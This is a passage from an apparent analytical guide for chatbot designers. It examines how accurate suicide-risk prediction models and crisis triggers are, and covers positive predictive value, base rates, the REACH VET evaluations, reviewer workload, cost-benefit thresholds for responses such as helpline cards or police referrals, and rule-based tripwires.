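In a case-control study, the researchers choose the base rate. Cansel and colleagues, in a 2023 study from Turkey that the review includes, compared the records of patients who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with those of healthy people. Cases made up 45% of the sample, and the positive predictive value (PPV) was 83.5%. But the model's likelihood ratio was only 6.2, which gives a PPV of about 12% at the 2.1% base rate of the cohort studies. Spittal and colleagues made this correction for all the case-control studies, which is why their summary shows similar PPVs for case-control and cohort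 studies.

Even after the correction, the comparison may be too easy. It is easier to tell someone in an emergency department from a healthy person than to predict which of two distressed patients will attempt suicide next month. The Turkish study also looked at attempts that had already happened.

Inflated base rates may explain why published averages differ so much. *Methods and interventions to predict and tackle suicide risk* (Benrimoh, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Somé and colleagues that found a mean PPV of 41% across machine-learning models, more than twice the best pooled figure in Spittal's review. A simple average of published PPVs combines samples in which half the people are cases with samples in which one in a thousand is, so it doesn't describe any real setting.

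A sound cohort study can also find a good AUROC but a poor PPV, because AUROC does not depend on how many non-cases there are. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), Simon and colleagues used US health records to build models that predicted suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a visit. For visits to mental health specialists, the AUROC was 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide.

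At these rates, flagging the top 5% of 100,000 visits would flag 5,000. About 270 of those would be followed by an attempt and 13 by a death, so about 4,730 would be false alarms even for attempts. The ranking is good. In 85% of comparisons, a visit followed by an attempt scores higher than one that isn't. But there are about 158 visits without an attempt for every visit with one, so even the small share of them that score high outnumbers the true cases.

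More elaborate models have not done much better. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model for the same kind of visit with a combination of three models that used detailed information about timing. The AUROC for suicide attempts ranged from 0.846 to 0.858 across the versions. With a cut-off at the top 1%, the PPV was 10.4% for the simple model and 11.1% for the elaborate one, and both missed more than 80% of attempts.

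### The earlier reviews and the NICE guideline

Earlier results were also disappointing. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. Most of those studies had tested risk factors one at a time, so the paper recommended moving to machine-learning algorithms that could combine many of them.

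Clinicians meanwhile used questionnaires and scales to sort patients into high and low risk. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled 70 studies of these tools and of biological tests, and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. The self-harm figure is higher than the 17% for machine learning, but many of the patients had recently harmed themselves, so their base rate was higher. In the high-quality studies, the PPV for self-harm was only 16.1%. An earlier review had estimated that 16.3% of patients who have recently harmed themselves do so again, so a high-risk label seems to have added almost no information.

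Carter and colleagues also repeat a calculation by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny for a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a psychiatric unit where 500 patients in 100,000 die by suicide each year, two thirds of the test's alerts would be false. With a more realistic 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), by Belsher and colleagues, found the same gap between ranking and prediction in 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Overall accuracy was 0.80 or higher in most of them, but the positive predictive value (PPV) for suicide was 1% or less. In 2025, Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine learning does no better than the old scales, contrary to what Franklin and colleagues had hoped.

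The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, had advised against such scales even before Carter's review. In its current self-harm guideline, from 2022, NICE says clinicians should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. Clinicians should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

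NICE had little evidence when it wrote this advice. The Oxford psychiatrists Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's evidence review was too narrow to support such firm recommendations. Elsewhere, they counted only two studies of prediction models in the review. Their criticism of the process seems fair, but Spittal and colleagues have since examined much more evidence and saw no reason to change the advice.

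People who repeat the advice sometimes get the statistics wrong. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) states that risk tools have a PPV below 5% and are therefore "wrong over 95% of the time", but a PPV below 5% means they are wrong about over 95% of the people they flag. Simon's model, with its cut-off at the top 5%, classifies about 95% of all visits correctly because most visits lead to no attempt and get no flag. A vendor can truthfully advertise that 95% accuracy, so a buyer has to ask whether a percentage refers to all cases or only to flagged ones.

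NICE's advice is for professionals who treat people after self-harm. It doesn't bind chatbot companies, but its reasoning still applies to them. If clinicians with medical records shouldn't use a risk score to decide who gets care, a company with only a few messages needs a strong reason to think its own score is better.

### What can be said for risk scores

Simon's figures also provide the best argument for using the score. Flagged visits were followed by 270 attempts, 43% of the total, and 13 deaths, 48% of the total. A clinic that can telephone only one patient in twenty would do far better choosing by score than at random. But this doesn't make any single alert trustworthy, and the clinic would still miss about 358 attempts among the patients it didn't call.

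In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that critics have relied on the wrong measures. They say that positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who come to harm, depends on the cut-off, and that the right cut-off depends on the response to a flag. A low PPV may be acceptable if the response does no harm and has other benefits, and some economic studies have found inexpensive follow-up worthwhile at a PPV below 1%. They would rather give clinicians a probability than a label, and would judge a model partly by its calibration, such as whether about 2% of the people it gives a 2% risk come to harm.

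No positive predictive value (PPV) is too low for every purpose. Showing a helpline number on the screen requires less evidence than calling the police. But using probabilities helps a monitor less than it helps a doctor. A doctor can weigh a 2% risk together with everything else about the patient, while an automatic trigger either fires or doesn't, so the company has to pick a cut-off and accept the false alarms it produces.

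The two authors later reviewed the field with three others. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 statistical and machine-learning models. The median AUROC was 0.82 in development and 0.81 in tests on new data, which is comparable to models in other areas of medicine. The reviewers picked out five models with good ranking and calibration in external tests. One is OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness, and the other four are Simon's. They conclude that blanket criticism of prediction models is "not evidence-based" and too pessimistic.

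Their own findings are less encouraging than that conclusion. All 167 models were at high risk of bias in development, and researchers had checked calibration for only 15 of them at that stage. Simon's models for suicide death, among the favoured five, overestimated risk by a factor of two to four for patients above the 99.5th percentile, the group a monitor with a strict cut-off would flag.

Neither side of this dispute is quite neutral. Fazel led the development of OxMIS, and the 2025 review with the poor PPVs shares four authors with the review of older scales. The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what to do with them. Spittal and colleagues want every patient who has self-harmed to get a proper assessment, so no score would be needed to decide who gets one. Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that services have limited resources and that clinicians already ration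 by judgement.

#### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has acted on suicide risk scores nationally since 2017, through a programme called REACH VET. Each month a model scores patients from their health records, and the programme flags the top 0.1% at each facility. It flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator tells the clinician of each flagged patient, and the clinician reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and may offer a safety plan or closer follow-up.

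Evaluating this is hard because people tend to enter the top tier at a bad moment, and many would improve anyway. To account for this, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) made three comparisons. It compared the six months before a flag with the six months after, compared that change with the change among patients just below the cut-off, and then compared the difference between the two groups with the same difference in 2014 and 2015, when no programme existed.

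Flagged patients completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 5 percentage points more than the comparison groups would predict. Before adjustment for age and sex, this difference was 2 points. Among patients with no recent safety plan, the share who received one rose by 8 points. McCarthy and colleagues found no difference in deaths. Even in this extreme tier, 0.28% of patients died by suicide within six months, so more than 99 in 100 flagged patients did not die by suicide in that period.

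Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no association between the program and deaths from suicide or from any cause. The hazard ratio for suicide (below 1 would mean fewer deaths) was 1.25 at 12 months and 0.92 at 24 months, and both confidence intervals included 1. Suicide is so rare that the evaluation could easily have missed a modest benefit. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

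REACH VET shows that a large health service can use a risk score to direct care to patients, and that this care may prevent some suicide attempts. The programme has not been shown to save lives. Neither evaluation compared the score with a simpler way of choosing patients, such as selecting those with a recent attempt, so the benefit may come mostly from the outreach rather than the model. A chatbot company that copied the score without the clinicians would leave out the more promising part of the programme.

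#### Newer models for short periods and young people

PPVs are higher in some studies of predictions over a shorter period or for a narrower group, mostly because the base rate is higher. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report*, Nock and colleagues combined health records with patients' survey answers and identified two thirds of the attempts in the following month with a PPV of about 30%, which is higher than any of the pooled PPVs in Spittal's review. But 12.9% of the patients attempted suicide within the month, so this PPV implies a likelihood ratio of only about 3. In a group with a base rate of 1.5%, the same ratio would give a PPV of about 4%.

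The study still gives good reason to keep looking for better tools, because clinicians' unaided judgement is a poor fallback. Their assessments had an AUROC of 0.67 for the next month and 0.60 for the next six. Asking people directly also appeared to add some information.

Where the base rate stays low, a shorter prediction window lowers the PPV. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* describes a recent model for veterans who have just left hospital, with a cut-off at the top 5% of predicted risk. The model identified 45% of suicide deaths within 180 days, with a PPV of 1.6%. For deaths within the first seven days, it identified a similar share (41%), but the PPV was only 0.19%, or roughly one correct alert in 530.

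Reported results for adolescents look stronger. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pools 42 studies of 1.4 million young people and reports an AUROC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. But only five of the studies tested a model on outside data. Nine were cross-sectional, so they measured everything at one time and couldn't show that a model predicts later events. The review also doesn't pool PPVs, so it doesn't show what share of alerts would be correct.

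In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 602 Chinese patients aged 15 to 24 with depression for 30 days after treatment. Among the 181 patients kept for testing the model, three of the 15 in the high-risk group attempted suicide (20%), compared with six of the other 166 (3.6%). Most of the attempts therefore came from patients with lower scores. One attempt more or less in the high-risk group would have changed its rate by nearly 7 percentage points. Sun and colleagues say the model isn't ready for clinical use, and the result is best read as a reason to run a larger study.

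### Emotion from faces and voices

A prediction of a suicide attempt can eventually be checked against what happened, but an emotion inferred from a face or voice cannot, because nobody can observe the emotion directly. Developers of emotion-inference software usually compare its output with what actors were told to portray, what observers thought they saw, or what the person reported feeling. A high score against one of these is weak evidence of a high score against the others.

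*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the standard review of the evidence on faces, examines the common view that each of six emotions, such as anger or sadness, has its own facial expression. It covers how reliably people make the expected face, how specific that face is to the emotion, and whether the findings hold across cultures and situations. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but expressions vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. Similar movements can express different emotions, and people often scowl for reasons unrelated to emotion.

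Reliability and specificity here correspond closely to the sensitivity and specificity of a trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that people scowl in 30% of the moments when they are angry and in 5% of all others. A scowl then has a likelihood ratio of 6 for anger, similar to that of the suicide models. If a user is angry 2% of the time, a detector that recognised scowls perfectly would be right about anger in 11% of its alerts. Better cameras wouldn't raise that figure, because the errors come from inferring anger from a scowl.

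A recital in the EU's AI Act lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of emotion recognition, so the legal restrictions partly reflect the scientific doubts. The same doubts apply to tone of voice, since a flat delivery might come from sadness, tiredness, a cold or a bad microphone. A suicide monitor that inferred sadness would also have to infer danger from it, and most sad people are not in danger of suicide. The invented service would have to show that voice adds information beyond the user's words before it took on the extra legal duties that voice analysis brings.

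### What to ask before using a score

A designer can ask a vendor, or a colleague who has built a model in-house, the following questions. Most of the weak results above lack a good answer to at least one of them.

- Outcome: what exactly counted as a case, and who recorded it? Hospital data can mislead even here. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, warn that a code for a new attempt may refer to an old one that the model already has among its inputs, which makes the model look better than it is. If the cases are messages that reviewers labelled as suicidal, the accuracy figure is about content and not about later attempts.

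- Time window: over what period does the prediction run, and from what moment? Seyedsalehi and colleagues found the intended moment of use unclear for 41% of the models and validations they reviewed. Some researchers counted backwards from the attempt, which nobody can do for a user whose future is unknown.

- Population: who was in the sample, and what was the base rate? Some studies compared people who came to hospital after an attempt with people who came for other reasons. To use such a model, a service would first have to know which of its users were about to go to hospital. The vendor should recalculate the PPV for the service's own base rate.

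- Outside validation: has anybody tested the finished model on people from another place or a later period? A random split of one sample, as in the Chinese study, doesn't count. Only 14 of the 167 models in Seyedsalehi's review had passed through any outside test. The test should cover calibration too, because a model can rank new patients well and still give them badly wrong probabilities.

- Errors by subgroup: what are the sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each group that uses the service? Haroz and colleagues, in one of the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, tested prediction in an American Indian health service and got a likelihood ratio of 1.3. A flag there raised the chance of self-harm from 1.9% to 2.5%, so it was almost worthless to those patients, and an average across all patients would have hidden that.

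## Calculating how many alerts will be right

A trigger's error rates mean little until the company combines them with the number of true cases among its own users. The calculation takes a few minutes, and the company can use it to rule out a trigger before building it.

### Finding a base rate

Few providers publish how often their users talk about suicide. OpenAI published the most useful estimates in October 2025: 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people a week. Anthropic describes the helpline banner in Claude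 and how well its models respond in tests, but not how often the banner appears. Ash is an app for mental-health support, so the 1% of its conversations with suicidal or self-harm content is probably too high a rate for a general chatbot.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its rates considerably. One reason is that a classifier's false alarms add to the count. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users, catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The true rate is then 0.11%. If it instead wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the true rate is only 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it published no error rates for the estimate, so 0.15% is best treated as a rough figure.

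The 0.15% figure also depends on a narrow definition, which covers only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent. Someone who wrote only "I wonder about death lately" would not be counted. A monitor meant to find every expression of suicidal ideation would have more true cases to find.

### From error rates to alerts

With a million weekly users, the invented service has about 1,500 true cases a week and 998,500 other users. The table assumes a trigger that catches 90% of true cases and shows the result at two levels of specificity.

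| Per week | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Missed cases | 150 | 150 |
| False alerts | 9,985 | 999 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 12% | 57% |
| False alerts per true alert | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Review time at five minutes an alert | 945 hours | 196 hours |

The general formula is PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)). When the condition is rare, at least half the alerts will be right only if the false-positive rate is no higher than about the sensitivity times the base rate, which here is 0.9 × 0.15%, or 0.135%. A monitor advertised as having 99% specificity has a false-positive rate of 1%, about seven times that limit.

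If the true base rate were 0.06%, the PPV at 99% specificity would drop from 12% to about 5%.

The difference between 99% and 99.9% specificity is also hard to measure. The model that judged Ash's conversations wrongly flagged five of 594, a specificity of 99.2%, and one or two more or fewer errors would have changed that figure noticeably. Even zero false alarms in a test on 3,000 non-cases would only just support a claim of 99.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that tests on a few hundred conversations can't tell which column of the table applies to its trigger.

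A company also can't assume 90% sensitivity. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alert reached the parent. The classifier, a later check or the delivery of the notice could have failed. A person who needs help depends on the sensitivity of the whole chain. If a classifier catches 90% of cases and reviewers pass on 80% of those, the chain catches 72%.

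Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per user. The table counts users per week, but many triggers check one message at a time. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week and the trigger wrongly fires on one harmless message in a thousand. If the errors are independent, 4.9% of harmless users will set it off at least once a week, so a specificity of 99.9% per message becomes about 95% per user. The trigger would then wrongly flag nearly 49,000 users instead of 999. In practice, fewer users would be affected because errors cluster. Somebody writing a crime novel, for example, will set off the same trigger repeatedly. A designer should still ask whether a vendor's figure is per message or per user.

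### Turning alerts into reviewer hours

If a reviewer can read alerts for 30 hours a week, the invented service needs about 32 reviewers at 99% specificity and seven at 99.9%. Those figures leave out training, supervision and night shifts. They also assume five minutes per alert, but a reviewer reading a long conversation could easily need fifteen, which would triple the staff.

Understaffing lowers the monitor's sensitivity. Four reviewers can read 1,440 alerts a week. At 99% specificity, that is one alert in eight, and if they choose at random, they will reach about 170 of the 1,500 people the monitor is meant to find. At 99.9% specificity, they will reach about 830. When a person has to read each alert before anything happens, reducing false alarms can therefore help more people than catching a few more cases.

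A provider as large as OpenAI could not review every alert at these error rates. With 900 million weekly users, the trigger with 99% specificity would create about 850,000 hours of reading a week, enough to occupy 28,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to go through.

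An automatic second check can reduce the reviewers' load. Suppose a language model reads the invented service's 11,335 weekly alerts, removes 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers would then get about 2,280 alerts, of which 56% would be right, and the overall sensitivity would be 85.5%. The second check will remove fewer false alerts if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as reading a song lyric as a confession.

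### A present statement and a future death

The same trigger would perform far worse if the company used it to predict deaths. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses a suicide rate of about 15.3 per 100,000 people a year for US adults who have a primary care doctor. If the invented service's users had the same rate, about 153 of them would die by suicide in a year, or about three a week. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90%.

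| What the trigger looks for | Cases per million users | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement this week | 1,500 | 12% | 57% |
| Suicide within the next year | 153 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Suicide within the next week | 3 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

With 99% specificity, about one in 3,800 alerts predicting suicide within the week would be right. Accuracy is the same in every row, so the difference in the share of alerts that are right comes entirely from the base rate.

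In practice, the accuracy would also be lower, because a future death depends on events that haven't happened yet. The suicide models in Spittal's review had a pooled sensitivity of 45% and a pooled specificity of 95%. At that accuracy, predictions for one year would identify 69 of the 153 deaths and produce about 50,000 false alerts.

Detecting statements perfectly would not solve the problem either. Suppose all three users who will die this week are among the 1,500 who make an explicit statement. A trigger that flagged exactly those 1,500 would have a PPV of 100% for statements but only 0.2% for deaths within the week.

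National figures show a similar gap. A 2020 US survey cited in *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* found that more than 12 million adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, over 3 million had made a plan and over 1 million had attempted it. Ross and colleagues give 48,344 suicide deaths for 2018, or roughly one for every 250 adults who had seriously thought about suicide.

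Alex Pokorny, whose hypothetical test appears in Carter's review, also followed real patients. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, report that only 3.7% of the patients he classed as high-risk later died by suicide, and that he had classed most of the patients who died by suicide as low-risk. They conclude that services should stop choosing patients by risk and try to give everyone an adequate standard of care.

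Serious threats of violence appear to be rarer still, judging by referrals to the police. OpenAI made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that rate, a service with a million users, rather than OpenAI's 900 million, would make about one referral a year. OpenAI published no breakdown, and the count omits threats OpenAI missed and includes any mistaken referrals. But even if the invented service had ten real cases a year, a trigger with 99.9% specificity would produce about 52,000 false alerts a year.

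### When an alert justifies acting

Whether a PPV of 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Let p be the probability that the person needs the response. Let B be the benefit to someone who needs it and H the harm to someone who doesn't, both in the same units and compared with doing nothing. The expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so acting is worthwhile when

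p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, so the company should act when

p > H / (H + B).

Put another way, B divided by H is the largest number of false alarms worth accepting for each correct alert.

Suppose that a helpline card does one unit of harm, mostly annoyance, to a user who doesn't need it, and an average of 100 units of good to a user who does. Many people in need will ignore the card, but a few will call, and the call may matter a great deal. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. Even the trigger with 99% specificity passes easily, since it produces seven unneeded cards for each needed one, and the good outweighs the harm as long as there are fewer than a hundred.

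The formula also covers measures that need no trigger. A small permanent link to a helpline does less good than a card (say 20 units), but it bothers almost nobody (say 0.01 units). Its threshold of 0.05% is below the base rate of 0.15%, so the company should show the link to everyone, which it can do without reading any messages. Nielssen and colleagues recommend something similar for patients.

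Suppose an unneeded police visit does 1,000 units of harm and a needed one does 5,000 units of good, allowing for visits that come too late or make things worse. The threshold is then 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. At 99.9% specificity the PPV is 57%, so it looks as if the company should send the police.

That would be a mistake, because the 57% is the probability that the user made an explicit statement, and p has to be the probability that the user needs a police visit. Suppose 5% of people who make such a statement are in immediate danger and would benefit from a visit. Then p is 57% × 5%, or about 2.9%, far below the threshold. The company would send the police to about 34 people who didn't need them for each one who did.

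A company can make a similar mistake by comparing the threshold with the PPV of all alerts instead of the PPV of the alerts that a change adds. A designer usually gets more sensitivity by accepting more false alarms. Suppose that loosening the cut-off raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and lowers specificity from 99.9% to 99%. This adds 150 true alerts and nearly 9,000 false ones, so only 1.6% of the added alerts are right. The PPV of all alerts together is still 12%. The change is worthwhile for the card, because its threshold is 1%, but it would do more harm than good for a response with a threshold of 10%.

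If each alert also costs c to review or follow up, the threshold rises to (H + c) / (H + B). When a response does almost no harm, the cost of staff may largely determine the threshold.

### What researchers have measured

Ross and colleagues did this kind of analysis for primary care. They simulated US adults over a lifetime and varied the accuracy of a hypothetical risk model. Each patient the model flagged got a short assessment costing $76, and most then accepted one of two treatments. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, which cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

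| At 95% specificity | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity needed | 17% (95% interval 7–37%) | 36% (23–60%) |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

When Ross and colleagues halved the population's risk of suicide, the sensitivity needed for follow-up calls doubled to 34%, but the PPV needed for predicting attempts stayed at about 0.8%. The unchanged PPV follows from the threshold formula, which includes harms and benefits but no base rate. When they instead halved the effect of the calls, the PPV needed doubled to 1.6%.

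Several existing models pass these tests, including Simon's, which had a sensitivity of 48% at 95% specificity. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend pilot programmes. They do not recommend wide use, because most of the evidence on the treatments comes from people who sought help in an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a similar analysis of OxMIS in England, which found that giving more intensive care to patients with a predicted risk above 1% saved money and slightly improved health.

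A chatbot company can't simply adopt a PPV of 0.8% as its standard, because that figure assumes that a clinician assesses each flagged patient and that the treatment has evidence from trials. The analysis also leaves out harms such as stigma, because Ross and colleagues found no data on them from primary care. H is therefore effectively zero, and the threshold comes almost entirely from the cost of care. At that PPV, about 124 people are wrongly flagged for each correct alert, so even a small harm to each of them could change the result.

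Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) approached cost differently in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*. They used Maryland health records to compare 1,944 people who had died by suicide with several other groups, including about 847,000 living hospital patients. Their best model for the hospital patients gave these results.

| Share of patients flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
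|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 87% | 1.8% |
| Top 1% | 75% | 15.5% |
| Top 0.1% | 47% | 96.1% |

Flagging the top 10% would mean intervening with about 95,000 people, which Kitchen and colleagues consider too many. Of the three cut-offs, the top 0.1% is best if PPV and sensitivity count equally, and the top 1% is best if sensitivity counts ten times as much. Kitchen and colleagues treat this weighting as a measure of cost, but whoever uses the model has to choose it. The study did not measure financial costs or harm to patients, so it shows how the weighting determines the best cut-off but not which weighting is right.

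The PPV of 96% is far higher than any in the reviews, and there is reason to doubt it would be as high in use. Suicides made up 0.23% of the sample, about 15 times the yearly rate in Ross's population. At that yearly rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of roughly 60%. The records of people who died also ended seven days before their death, a date that nobody knows for a living patient. Kitchen and colleagues say the models need testing on new data.

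They also tested for fairness, which they defined as a difference in sensitivity of no more than 10 percentage points between groups. They report no bias by age, sex or race, although the gap for age reached 20 points in their preferred type of model. Gaps between clinical groups were larger, and some models had a sensitivity up to 56 points higher for people with a psychiatric diagnosis than for people without one. A model trained on health records tends to miss people who have had little health care.

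An earlier study by Coley and colleagues found large racial gaps in suicide prediction. According to MDedge, one of their two models identified 41% of the suicides among White patients, 7% among American Indian and Alaskan Native patients, and 3% among Black patients. They explained that models based on health records may be less accurate for patients with poorer access to care (Psychiatric News, 2021).

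A chatbot company has no such records, but its trigger may work less well in some languages or dialects. If a tenth of the invented service's users write in a way that halves the trigger's sensitivity to 45%, the overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 85.5%. The company might not notice that drop, even though the trigger misses 55% of the cases in that group. The company therefore has to repeat the calculation for each group it can lawfully identify.

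### Choosing a threshold without knowing the costs

The amounts of harm and benefit in the examples are invented, and nobody has measured the real amounts for a chatbot. To measure B for a helpline card, a company would need to know how many people call because of the card and how much the call helps them. To measure H, it would need to know how many users stop confiding in the service after an unwanted card, and what happens as a result. People also value the same outcome differently. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that some clinicians worry more about missing a case and others about intervening needlessly, and that patients differ too.

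The company doesn't always need to know the exact ratio of benefit to harm. If the card does between ten and a thousand times as much good to a person in need as harm to anyone else, the threshold lies between 0.1% and 9%. A trigger with a PPV of 12% exceeds every threshold in that range, so the company can show the card. In the states that require a referral, the legislature has already decided that the card is worth its false alarms.

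Whether a police visit is worthwhile depends on the guesses. With p at 2.9%, the benefit of a visit must be more than 34 times its harm. Someone thinking mainly of the life a visit might save could believe that it is, but someone who has seen a visit go badly probably would not. The estimate that one in 20 people need a visit is also a guess, and if the figure were one in five, the benefit would have to be only about eight times the harm.

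The company has to settle this disagreement by deciding how many unneeded visits it would accept for each needed one, because more data on the trigger's accuracy wouldn't settle it. It should write down that number and its reasons before it sees any alerts. Otherwise the engineer who sets the cut-off will make the decision without realizing it.

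## Building triggers from keywords and fixed rules

Once a company decides how many false alarms it will accept for each response, it can look for triggers that stay within that limit. The simplest are tripwires, which fire on something anybody can verify in the record. This table sorts tripwires by what they check.

| Kind of tripwire | Example | What it misses | What sets it off needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
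| Phrase list | A message contains "want to die" | Indirect language and new slang | Jokes, lyrics, homework |
| Rule on requests | A user asks for dangerous information | People in danger who never ask | Nurses, novelists, worried parents |
| Rule on events | A banned user opens a new account, or someone uploads a known file | Anything nobody has recorded before | Shared devices, mistaken bans |
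| Rule on use | A conversation runs for four hours | People who write one short message | Long games, study sessions, night shifts |
| Rule on output | The chatbot's draft reply contains harmful detail | People in danger who ask for nothing harmful | Legitimate medical and safety answers |

### Checking the reply instead of the user

A rule applied to a chatbot's output requires no inference about the user. A program checks each draft reply before the user sees it, and blocks or rewrites the reply if it would help someone hurt themselves or others. The rule doesn't depend on why the user asked, so it works the same way whether they lie about the reason, tell the truth or give no reason.

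Checking a draft answer for dangerous instructions avoids much of the legal trouble described earlier, because the result is not a conclusion about the user's mental state or health. It is also easier to test. The company can generate 100,000 harmless drafts and count the false alarms, which is enough to measure a specificity of 99.9% properly, without collecting any user's conversations. When there is a false alarm, the user usually loses only part of an answer, although that matters to a nurse who needs it.

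The company can still undo the advantage by logging blocked replies under each account. It needs only a weekly count for each rule to tell whether the rule works.

An output rule's main weakness is that it limits the harm the service does but doesn't bring anyone help. It doesn't protect a user who writes that she wants to die and asks for nothing. The rule also needs a way to recognise harmful detail. A list of forbidden words would block a leaflet on medicine safety, so companies tend to use classifiers, which also make mistakes.

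### Requests, events and hours of use

A rule about requests can also apply to all users equally. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence, such as historical ones, but to leave out operational detail, so the company does not have to work out which users are dangerous.

The request may still carry some information about the person. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, found that adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour wrote about lethal means more often than those without. A service can use this by adding a helpline to every answer about lethal means, without concluding anything about the individual. A rule applied to one request at a time will miss a purpose that only becomes clear over a long conversation.

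When a rule is triggered by an event, there is usually little dispute about whether the event happened. For example, when OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. But the event often depends on an earlier judgement. If the ban was a mistake, every later match repeats that mistake, so the user needs a way to appeal, which OpenAI offers. Matching known files has a narrower use, because it recognises only files that somebody has already catalogued and can't detect, for example, a typed message about suicide.

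A service can also count events. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes a trigger on Instagram that notifies parents who use its supervision feature if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. Instagram already blocks such searches and shows helplines. Requiring repetition should prevent many alerts caused by curiosity or homework, but the company has to store the earlier searches for the length of that period. The invented service needs such a counter anyway to comply with the Oregon and Connecticut rules on repeated statements.

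A timer can trigger rules based on how long someone has been using a system. New York's AI companion law requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires such a reminder, and a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. Neither law requires the operator to decide whether the user is lonely or unwell.

Hours of use are poor evidence of danger, however. Suppose that 1% of the invented service's users chat for four hours without a break in a given week, and that they are three times as likely as other users to make an explicit statement about suicidal planning or intent. Only about 44 of those 10,000 people would make one. That rate justifies a break reminder but is far too low to justify a human review. Time of day is also poor evidence. Bloom and colleagues found that adolescents' typing was most likely to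 contain suicide-related language between midnight and six in the morning, but the great majority of their nighttime typing was about something else.

### Why phrase lists fail in both directions

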